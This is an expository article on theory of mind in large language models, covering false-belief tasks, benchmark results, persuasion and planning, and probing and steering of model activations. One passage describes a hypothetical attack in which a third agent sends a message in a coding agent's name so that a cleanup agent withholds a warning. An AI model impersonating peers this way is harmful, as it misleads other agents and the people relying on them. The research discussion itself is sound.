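# Theory of mind in large language models, and how one model can model and be steered by another

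## What it means for one model to have a picture of another mind

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain what others do by attributing mental states to them, such as beliefs, goals and knowledge. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in research on chimpanzees. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. Psychologists later studied theory of mind mostly in children, and more recently researchers have asked the same questions about large language models. These are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

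Much of this research tests whether a model can follow the beliefs of people in a story. But language models now also share tasks, negotiate and play games with other language models. A model's peer is another language model, or an agent built on one, in the same interaction. How well the model does depends partly on what it assumes about that peer. Questions that psychologists devised for a child watching two dolls then apply to language models, but some of the terms, especially "belief", need more care than they did in the original experiments.

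### The Sally-Anne story

The dolls are Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally saw the marble go in and did not see it come out. This assumes that her belief stayed the same when the marble moved, which adults take for granted. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, compare three logical formalisations of the story and find that all of them rely on a principle of inertia, which says that a belief persists unless the believer acquires a contrary one. The prediction also assumes that Sally wants the marble, as Leslie (2000) points out. If she had lost interest in it, her belief about where it is would give her no reason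 to look in the basket.

Psychologists call this a false-belief task. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's location, without considering what Sally believes. Because Sally's belief is false, a correct prediction suggests that the child takes her mental state, rather than the state of the world, to cause her action (Bloom and German, 2000). Most typically developing children over four answer correctly, and younger ones tend to name the box. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a child fails to understand that beliefs can be false. Bloom and German note that the task is hard even for a child who does understand this, since the child still has to follow what two characters do.

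Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a first-order belief attribution, because it concerns one person's belief about the world. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order, and each further "thinks that" adds an order. In one variant of the story Sally cheats and watches through the keyhole as the marble moves. If Anne does not notice, the answers come out like this:

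| Question | Order | Original story | Sally peeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | none | box | box |
| Where does Sally think it is? | first | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | second | basket | basket |

In the keyhole version, Sally knows where the marble is, but Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. The classic second-order test has the same structure. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and go their separate ways. Somebody later tells each of them that the truck has gone to the church, and neither learns that the other has heard. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, although both of them know the truck is at the church.

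Children usually pass second-order tasks between five and seven. Researchers disagree about whether they need the extra time to grasp that mental states can nest, or simply because longer stories put more load on memory and language. According to Blackburn and colleagues, the evidence rests largely on two stories, one about an ice-cream truck and a simpler one, about a puppy, that narrowed the age gap. Similarly, a language model that fails a higher-order task may lack some understanding of minds, or it may just have lost track of a long plot.

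### Predicting behaviour, understanding it and changing it

A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the Sally-Anne test and does not mention beliefs. Researchers who study animal cognition have long faced the same problem. *Chimpanzee minds* describes a chimpanzee that groups pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display, expects a charge to follow, and gets out of the way. The chimpanzee could do all of this without a concept of what the other animal thinks or wants.

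Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give the capacities separate names. Associative theory of mind maps cues to behaviour, as the rule about last-seen locations does. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding to choose actions that will change what someone else believes and therefore does.

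An example from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) shows the difference. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north. A rule learned from watching him on earlier days would work as well for this as a theory of his mind.

Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. She may have noticed that he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His using that door is an excellent predictor that he will find the truck, but urging him out of it would not help, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot and would walk round the building to get there. Getting him to look out of the south window would work, because it would change that belief. In a harder version from Ho and colleagues, Grace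 wants to keep the truck's location from a coworker, Luke, who is in the room. She could say that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke does not. Talk of T-shirts does not ordinarily lead people to Lebanese food, so past observation is unlikely to suggest this plan, and she has to derive it from what each man believes and wants.

A person can also influence someone without modelling their mind. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she might come to use it more often. Ho and colleagues call this "habit", meaning the repetition of whatever has brought rewards before. It's a worry with language models because developers train many of them by reinforcing outputs that human raters prefer. A model could plausibly pick up persuasive habits from this training without a causal picture of the people it persuades.

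There is some evidence from children that these abilities develop separately. In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) tested whether people understand that beliefs and desires jointly cause actions. To get Anne to go to the post office, you have to make sure both that she believes it is open and that she has something to send. To stop her from going, you only have to remove either the belief or the desire. Somebody who understands this should therefore intervene on both more often to start an action than to prevent one. Adults intervened on both 89% of the time to start an action and 53% of the time to prevent one, and children aged eight to ten did so 94% and 63% of the time. Children aged five to seven did so 78% and 74% of the time, which is not a reliable difference, even though children of that age ordinarily pass the Sally-Anne test.

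Choosing an intervention is harder than answering one question about Sally, so the researchers also gave other young children an easier task, in which they only had to predict whether a proposed intervention would work. These children did expect a single change to be better at preventing an action than at causing one. They still did not expect changing both belief and desire to be better at producing a new action than changing only one. This makes it less likely that the difficulty of choosing explains the whole result.

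The 2025 paper *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* applies this distinction to models. A model that predicts Sally will look in the basket may have a causal understanding of her mind or a purely associative one. Failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a causal understanding. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did poorly when Moore and colleagues gave it a task that required finding out what a target believed, but the researchers caution that limits on multi-step planning or working memory could produce the same pattern.

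### What a peer's "belief" can be

The Sally-Anne story can easily be retold with software agents. Suppose a coding agent saves a data file in one folder and turns to other work, and a cleanup agent then moves the file to a different folder. The coding agent will presumably look in the old folder, because its context, the text it has to work from, still gives the old path.

A model's belief can mean the information in its context, which is the sense closest to what Sally saw. That information depends on more than the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the task. If the harness inserts a notice whenever a file moves, the coding agent is in the same position as Sally at the keyhole. To predict the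 agent's behaviour, a peer needs information about the harness as well.

A model can also have information in its context and ignore it. That is a reason to define belief by the answers and choices a model would produce. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. They asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a given player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts as though it has a belief about a case, a single number *z* between 0 and 1, inferred from some of its responses, should predict the rest. For decisions with a stated threshold *τ*, they modelled the probability that the model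 acts as

logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)],

where the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The parameter α allows for a general bias towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply choices depend on belief. Take α = 0, β = 2, a belief of 0.6 and an instruction to act above one third. The odds of the belief are 1.5 and those of the threshold 0.5. Their ratio is 3, squaring it gives odds of 9, and so the model should act 90% of the time.

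For the most capable models, the single number put held-out responses in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities capable models stated when asked were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. The study covers only yes-or-no questions, so I would not assume the same holds for other kinds. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shifted as a model reasoned, so it can make sense to assign them to one running instance, with its particular context, rather than to the underlying network. Two copies of the same model can disagree, so a model can be wrong to assume that even its own copy knows whatever it knows.

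In games, a model often needs to predict a peer's strategy, which we can write as a probability distribution over the peer's actions. Suppose a peer in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Playing paper against it then wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%. A model can exploit that pattern without considering what the peer thinks, so an accurate forecast of strategy may be no more than association. The forecast becomes theory of mind when it is based on what the peer knows or wants, for instance that the peer has not yet seen its opponent switch to paper.

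None of these meanings requires the peer to be conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes several philosophical accounts of belief. On some of them, believing something is only being disposed to act in certain ways, while others also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that an observer can interpret as beliefs from behaviour, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that the term leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. Either way, they are enough to predict where the coding agent will look.

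### Prompts about minds, and what happens inside the network

Meta-prompting can mean two things. In one practice, a prompt governs how a model reasons. The most relevant prompts here are theory-of-mind prompts, which instruct a model to consider what other agents know, think or will do before it acts. For example, the cleanup agent might be instructed to ask itself who else expects to find a file before moving it. In the other practice, one model writes prompts for another. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the harness as a kind of automatic prompt engineer, and a language model can do that job too. A theory-of-mind prompt may change the cleanup agent's picture of its peer, whereas a prompt that the cleanup agent writes for the coding agent changes the coding agent's context.

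Looking for a belief inside a model requires some knowledge of how the model processes text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, where a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose vector might start with features of both the animal and the sport and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens. The numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text are its activations.

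A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. They might run the model on thousands of stories, in half of which Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two halves. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations carry information about Sally's belief, but the model may not use it. Activation steering tests whether it does by adding a chosen direction to the activations in mid-computation and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers commonly call what a probe can read the model's "internal belief" and what the model says when asked its "verbal belief", and the two can disagree.

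With these tools, the question of whether a model has theory of mind splits into four questions that can have different answers. For the cleanup agent, the first is whether its activations represent where the coding agent thinks the file is. The second is whether that representation is accurate. It could be wrong if the coding agent has already received a notice of the move. The third is whether the cleanup agent uses the representation when it acts. It might answer correctly when asked where the coding agent will look, but still move the file without leaving a note. The fourth is whether someone can exploit the representation. A third agent could send a message in the coding agent's name saying that it already has the new path, and a cleanup agent that takes its peers' knowledge into account would then see no reason to warn anyone.

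## How well models answer questions about what others believe

Researchers have mostly tested theory of mind in language models by giving them a short story and asking what one of the characters thinks or will do. Scores on such questions rose quickly after 2020. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether the models got better at theory of mind or at something else that produces the same answers.

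### Early scores and a transparent bag

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about the same as six-year-olds.

The published version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses a much stricter scoring rule. Each task now has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each of the four. A model gets credit only if it solves all eight, so a model that always names the object's old location scores zero. A GPT-3 model from November 2022, newer than the one that scored 70%, solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4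 solved 75%, again about as many as six-year-olds.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail or two. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving it a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. It gave 98% when the story said that Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

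The model was not consistently wrong. With the transparent bag and a different sentence to complete ("She loves eating"), it favored popcorn over chocolate, 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported chocolate here too, apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, and it would be silly to say it has learned 99% of multiplication.

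Another explanation is that the model can reason about beliefs well enough but lacks knowledge about transparent containers. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by spelling out one missing inference at a time. In their stories, a character such as Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam". The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so a guess would be right half the time.

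| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the physical world, since a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The results only partly support this. Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference. Telling it that Anna recognised the contents helped most, and that is a statement about her mind. Getting from what someone sees to what they know seems to be the kind of inference that theory of mind should supply.

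### Comparisons with people

People also struggle with some of these alterations. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested variants like Ullman's on 757 people, who failed half of them. GPT models also did poorly. People and models might both have stuck to a familiar script, or both might have overlooked the physical change, and the results do not show which. But the results undermine the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind finds the alterations trivial.

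The main part of the study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test. The models and the people were all close to perfect on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters in the Strange Stories say things that are not literally true, such as lies, jokes or double bluffs.

GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her that they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story, but the expected answer is no. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its low score reflected caution about committing to an answer. Llama 2 outscored people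 on the original question, to which the answer is always no, but follow-up tests suggested that it was biased towards calling characters ignorant.

Keller and Eisenmann report that critics have objected that published tests like these were probably in GPT-4's training data. Strachan and colleagues had already written new items for each published test to address this concern, keeping the logic but changing the content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so it probably wasn't recalling particular stories. It could still have learned the general pattern of a false-belief story, which the new items share. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a separate set of tasks that researchers wrote from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points lower than people.

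*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a human control group on an adapted version of the Strange Stories. The older and smaller models' accuracy depended heavily on how many clues a story contained, and distracting information reduced it somewhat. GPT-4o did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

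New items and hand-made alterations still cover only a few of the possible stories. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for difficult ones with a program called ExploreToM. (The section on planning covers an agentic version.)

The program builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. Each action is a function that updates the state of the world and what every character believes about it. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the room, the program records that Anne knows the apple is salted, and that Beth knows that Anne knows. It can also add a secret observer. If Diane watches unseen, she knows about the salt too, but Beth does not know that she does. Because the program tracks the world and each character's beliefs, it can generate questions with correct answers without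 using a language model. In a check of 100 questions, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time.

To find hard stories, ExploreToM extends partial stories a few actions at a time and gives each partial story *s* a score:

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*).

Here g(*s*) is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly. The second term, h(*s*), is a small penalty for partial stories that are unlikely to end up with the required features, such as a given number of characters. It equals 0.1 times the share of randomly sampled continuations that lack those features. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and 60% of the continuations lack the required features, then f(*s*) = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66. The search favours partial stories with low scores, so it moves towards stories whose questions the model gets wrong.

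The scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B are each model's worst result across 18 groups of stories, which the search had selected because that model did badly on them. GPT-4o scored lowest on stories in which objects move between containers and between rooms. Llama scored lowest on stories that involve moves between containers and allow for secret observers or distracted witnesses. On a random sample of questions from all the stories selected for that model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama scored 57%. Simple stories that these models do badly on are therefore not hard to find, but the 9% does not estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on stories that were not selected this way.

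Many of the failures had little to do with differing beliefs. About half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they concern, so a model can answer them by keeping track of the world alone. GPT-4o got only 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depend on the character. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) also generates new stories by program, but most of the models it tested were better at tracking the world than at tracking minds. The adversarial search may explain some of the difference, because it keeps stories that a model fails for any reason, including that the story has a long series of moves.

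Sclar and colleagues also used the program to produce training data. After training on about 80,000 examples, a small Llama model improved from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older false-belief benchmark. Its score stayed below 1% on FANToM, a benchmark based on long conversations, which the researchers attributed to the length of the texts. Ullman had warned that once a generator of test stories is published, models can train on its output, and a higher score no longer shows whether a model has learned a general principle or just covered more of the cases.

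### Higher orders of belief

The Sally-Anne story needs one order of belief, while "Ann thinks that Bob hopes that Cara knows that Dev suspects that Eve believes that Fay wants to leave" has six. Street and colleagues wrote stories and questions by hand to test this kind of nesting, and gave them to five models and a group of adults. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched the adults overall and did better than them on sixth-order questions, and that Google's Flan-PaLM came close to the adults overall.

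Long chains of "thinks that" probably tax people's working memory more than their grasp of other minds, and a model can attend to every word of the text while it answers. GPT-4's results on such questions therefore don't show that it understands minds more deeply than people do.

Nesting does not seem to be the main difficulty for later models either. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude on up to five levels of nested mental states. All of them answered every question at levels four and five correctly. The mistakes were all at level three and on the same questions, so those questions may have been awkward.

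### Do reasoning models resist alterations?

De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out a reasoning trace before they answer, to see whether this makes models more robust. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. They wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, which are public and may be in the training data. The table shows the average score on two questions per alteration, where 1 is fully correct. A half mark could mean, for example, that a model corrected itself when asked to explain.

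| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a wrong label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Label that is no use to the character | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Friend has told the character what is inside | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character filled and labelled the container | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
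| Object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Object moves from on top of one container to on top of another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character heard about the move beforehand | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are only 14 questions, but most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed on now cause few problems, and Claude does better with reasoning than without. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude wrongly answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it was already able to find.

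Almost every model still failed on two of the alterations. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on returning. Claude's reasoning summary instead described the story as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is only obvious to someone who can picture the room. That may be right, but the summary also looks very much like the result of matching the story to a familiar template. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks at the suitcase, as Pi and colleagues did with Anna's container, would help distinguish the two explanations. Knowing how many people give the expected answer would also be useful.

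Other evidence also suggests that reasoning can make a model too quick to assume a false belief. De Haan and colleagues report scores that Kim and colleagues (2025) collected on a paraphrased version of ToMi, which tests true beliefs as well as false ones. With little reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. With a lot of reasoning, it scored 99.5% and 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. A benchmark with only false beliefs would have shown a 37-point improvement. The larger o1 did not get worse on true beliefs as it reasoned more, but even at its highest reasoning setting it scored 97% on false beliefs and only 49% on true ones.

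### Writing down what every character believes

A model can answer correctly about one character and still make mistakes about the others. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. The model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box. But if asked to write down everyone's beliefs, it may add that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which is wrong because Bob has no way of knowing that she moved it.

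The benchmark contains 895 stories. In the first stage, a model lists the facts of the story and each character's relevant beliefs. Its F1 score combines the share of its statements that match a reference list with the share of the reference list that it covers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 62%, although it answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Skill at one task does not always come with skill at the other, since Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, came second at listing beliefs but ninth at answering questions.

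In the second stage, the model receives the reference statements and classifies them. Models were particularly poor at identifying whether information was private to one character, shared between some of them or public, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 75%. They labelled second- and third-order beliefs slightly more accurately than first-order ones, which again suggests that depth of nesting is not the main problem.

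The absolute scores are weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and in a trial on 21 stories its lists scored only 73% against lists written by people. GPT-5 decided which statements matched, and replacing it with a Llama model raised the scores by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. The more useful evidence comes from individual cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about something that happened while they were away.

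### Do the answers fit together?

If a model has a theory of how minds work, it should apply the same theory to different situations. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building two miniature worlds and using them with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine possible states of the world. Jason has a belief about each container, which gives nine possible sets of beliefs, and he likes apples, oranges or both, which gives three possible sets of desires. The researchers described all 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 combinations to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

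The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with a rule-based model of human reasoning that takes into account beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. Jason cannot see into the containers, so the prediction should depend only on his beliefs and desires, which can be combined in 27 ways. He should cross the room in just four of these cases, when he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box contains only that fruit, and thinks the basket contains some of the other. In the other 85% of cases, he should open the box. GPT-4o's predictions matched this full model better than they matched simpler versions that left out beliefs, desires or effort. GPT-4o also did better than the rule "always choose the box".

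Each situation in ContainerWorld has a counterpart in the second world, MovieWorld. It is set at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. The predictions for the two worlds should therefore correspond closely, but their correlation was only 0.48. GPT-4o still agreed most with the full rule-based model, though less than in ContainerWorld, and the next closest match was now a version that ignores beliefs altogether.

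The researchers then reversed the task by telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking about his beliefs or desires. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar in the two worlds (a correlation of 0.78), but its inferences about desires were much less similar (0.18).

Finally, they checked whether GPT-4o's inferences agreed with its own predictions within a single world. Suppose it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges. If the researchers then tell it that Jason likes oranges, without changing his beliefs, it should predict that he walks to the basket. The test measures only consistency, so GPT-4o could pass even if its inference about Jason were wrong. It was not reliably consistent in either world.

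The two worlds are not perfectly equivalent, however. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that contains both, but someone who dislikes romance cannot watch only the action half of an action romance. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. A sensible person might therefore answer differently in the two worlds, but the study compared the models' answers with a set of rules rather than with people's answers.

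This objection does not explain the inconsistency within each world, and I find that inconsistency the stronger result. The result still comes from only one model, which had to answer without first writing a reasoning trace. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any.

### What question-answering cannot show

Ullman argues that even if a model passed every test in this section, it would be reasonable to doubt that it had theory of mind, while still accepting the same tests as evidence that children have it. We judge minds partly by the process we think produces the behaviour. For example, a recorded voice that wishes you a nice day whenever you trip a sensor is not being friendly. Children have also encountered far less language than a model has, so they have had less opportunity to learn the answers without the understanding that the tests are meant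 to detect.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one at a time and gradually build a case from different kinds of evidence.

De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, count acting as if one had a skill as having it, at least for their purposes. They read the failures on altered stories as a lack of robustness in an ability that is largely present. Bloom and German's point that a wrong answer need not mean a lack of understanding applies here too. The two sides disagree less about the data than about whether something that odd phrasing can disrupt should be called an ability. The results so far rule out the idea that models merely repeat memorised stories, but models may still be using a large collection of narrower rules, one of which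 seems to have misfired in the case of the flower on the suitcase. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so stronger models may no longer make the same mistakes.

Better answers would not show how a model arrives at them, which is why researchers also look inside the network. They also would not show whether the model acts on its predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which means predicting mental states in words, from functional theory of mind, which means behaving in line with those predictions, and note that models with the literal kind do not always show the functional kind. A test question about Sally's belief prompts the model to consider that belief, but a cleanup agent that moves a file gets no such prompt to consider where the coding agent will look for it.

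## How a network keeps track of someone else's belief

Researchers study how a model answers questions about someone's belief by probing its activations while it reads a story, then changing some of them to see which affect the answer. Most of this work uses small open-weight models, whose activations anyone can inspect.

### Reading Noor's belief from attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, stories from a false-belief test called BigToM. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. A statement about the pitcher follows the story, which gives four combinations:

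| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true, and she believes it | false, and she doesn't believe it |
| Noor misses the swap | true, but she doesn't believe it | false, but she believes it |

The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and fitted two linear probes to each head. A probe has the form

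ŷ = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the head's output, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability. One probe had to predict whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor believed it.

Many heads carried enough information to tell whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, most heads did no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80%. A linear probe can recover her belief only if the network has already combined the statement's truth with whether she missed the swap. No weighted sum of those two facts gives her belief, because if she missed the swap, she rejects true statements and accepts false ones.

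Zhu and colleagues then steered the outputs of the most informative heads and asked the model what the characters believed. Random directions made almost no difference, and neither did the direction for "the character believes this". A direction for "the character believes this and it is false" had a large effect:

| Model | Right when the belief is true | Right when the belief is false | Right on both versions of a story |
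|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

After steering, Mistral-7B was better at telling the two kinds of story apart, but DeepSeek-7B got both versions right barely more often than before. Steering may only have made DeepSeek-7B more inclined to treat characters as mistaken.

Probes can also fit accidental patterns, because they have thousands of adjustable weights. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, using 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When they kept only the few directions along which the activations varied most, the probes usually stayed nearly as accurate. These results make it unlikely that the probes were just memorising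 labels. However, all the stories came from BigToM's templates, so the probes could still depend on their wording.

Even in the smallest model, probes detected whether a statement was true with 95% accuracy. They were less accurate at detecting the character's belief, reaching about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised accuracy by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama but made little difference in the largest one.

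The readings for characters' beliefs were also fragile. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant second statement. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help. The readings for what was true hardly changed. The fragility of the belief readings resembles that of models' answers, which suggests that at least some of the fragility in the answers arises before the model starts to write.

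Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains from steering than Zhu and colleagues did. They averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong completions of the same stories, then added that average to the model's activations as it answered. Llama-2-13B-chat's score for getting both versions of a story right rose from 47% to 91%. On a harder task that required inferring a belief from an action, its score rose from 31% to 87%.

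They describe the added vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But it also separates right completions from wrong ones, and adding it improved scores on control stories in which nothing happens that could make the character's belief false, such as one where a musician starts to play while Noor makes the coffee. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general push towards the right answer.

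### Bob, Carla and two drinks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced step by step how a network works out what a character believes, working mainly with Meta's Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, according to an earlier version of the paper.

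As the model reads, it tags each character, object and drink with an internal code, called an ordering ID, that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The model then copies the codes for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", so that position now holds the codes for the second character, second object and second drink.

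The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their codes to the last token. These copies act as a pointer. Attention heads compare the pointer with the records at earlier tokens, find the match at "coffee", and bring back the code stored there. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. This code means only "second drink", so the model needs another lookback to get the word "coffee".

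A language model reads from left to right, so it processes each drink without access to later questions. Labelling each drink with who put it where lets the model answer many possible questions without working out all the answers in advance.

The best evidence for the two-step account comes from an experiment where the account predicts an odd mistake. The researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with water. They copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. If those activations already contained the answer, the model should say "tea". If they contained only the code "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

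When the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", but when they copied them from after layer 56, it output "tea". Between these ranges, the model apparently uses the pointer to retrieve the word.

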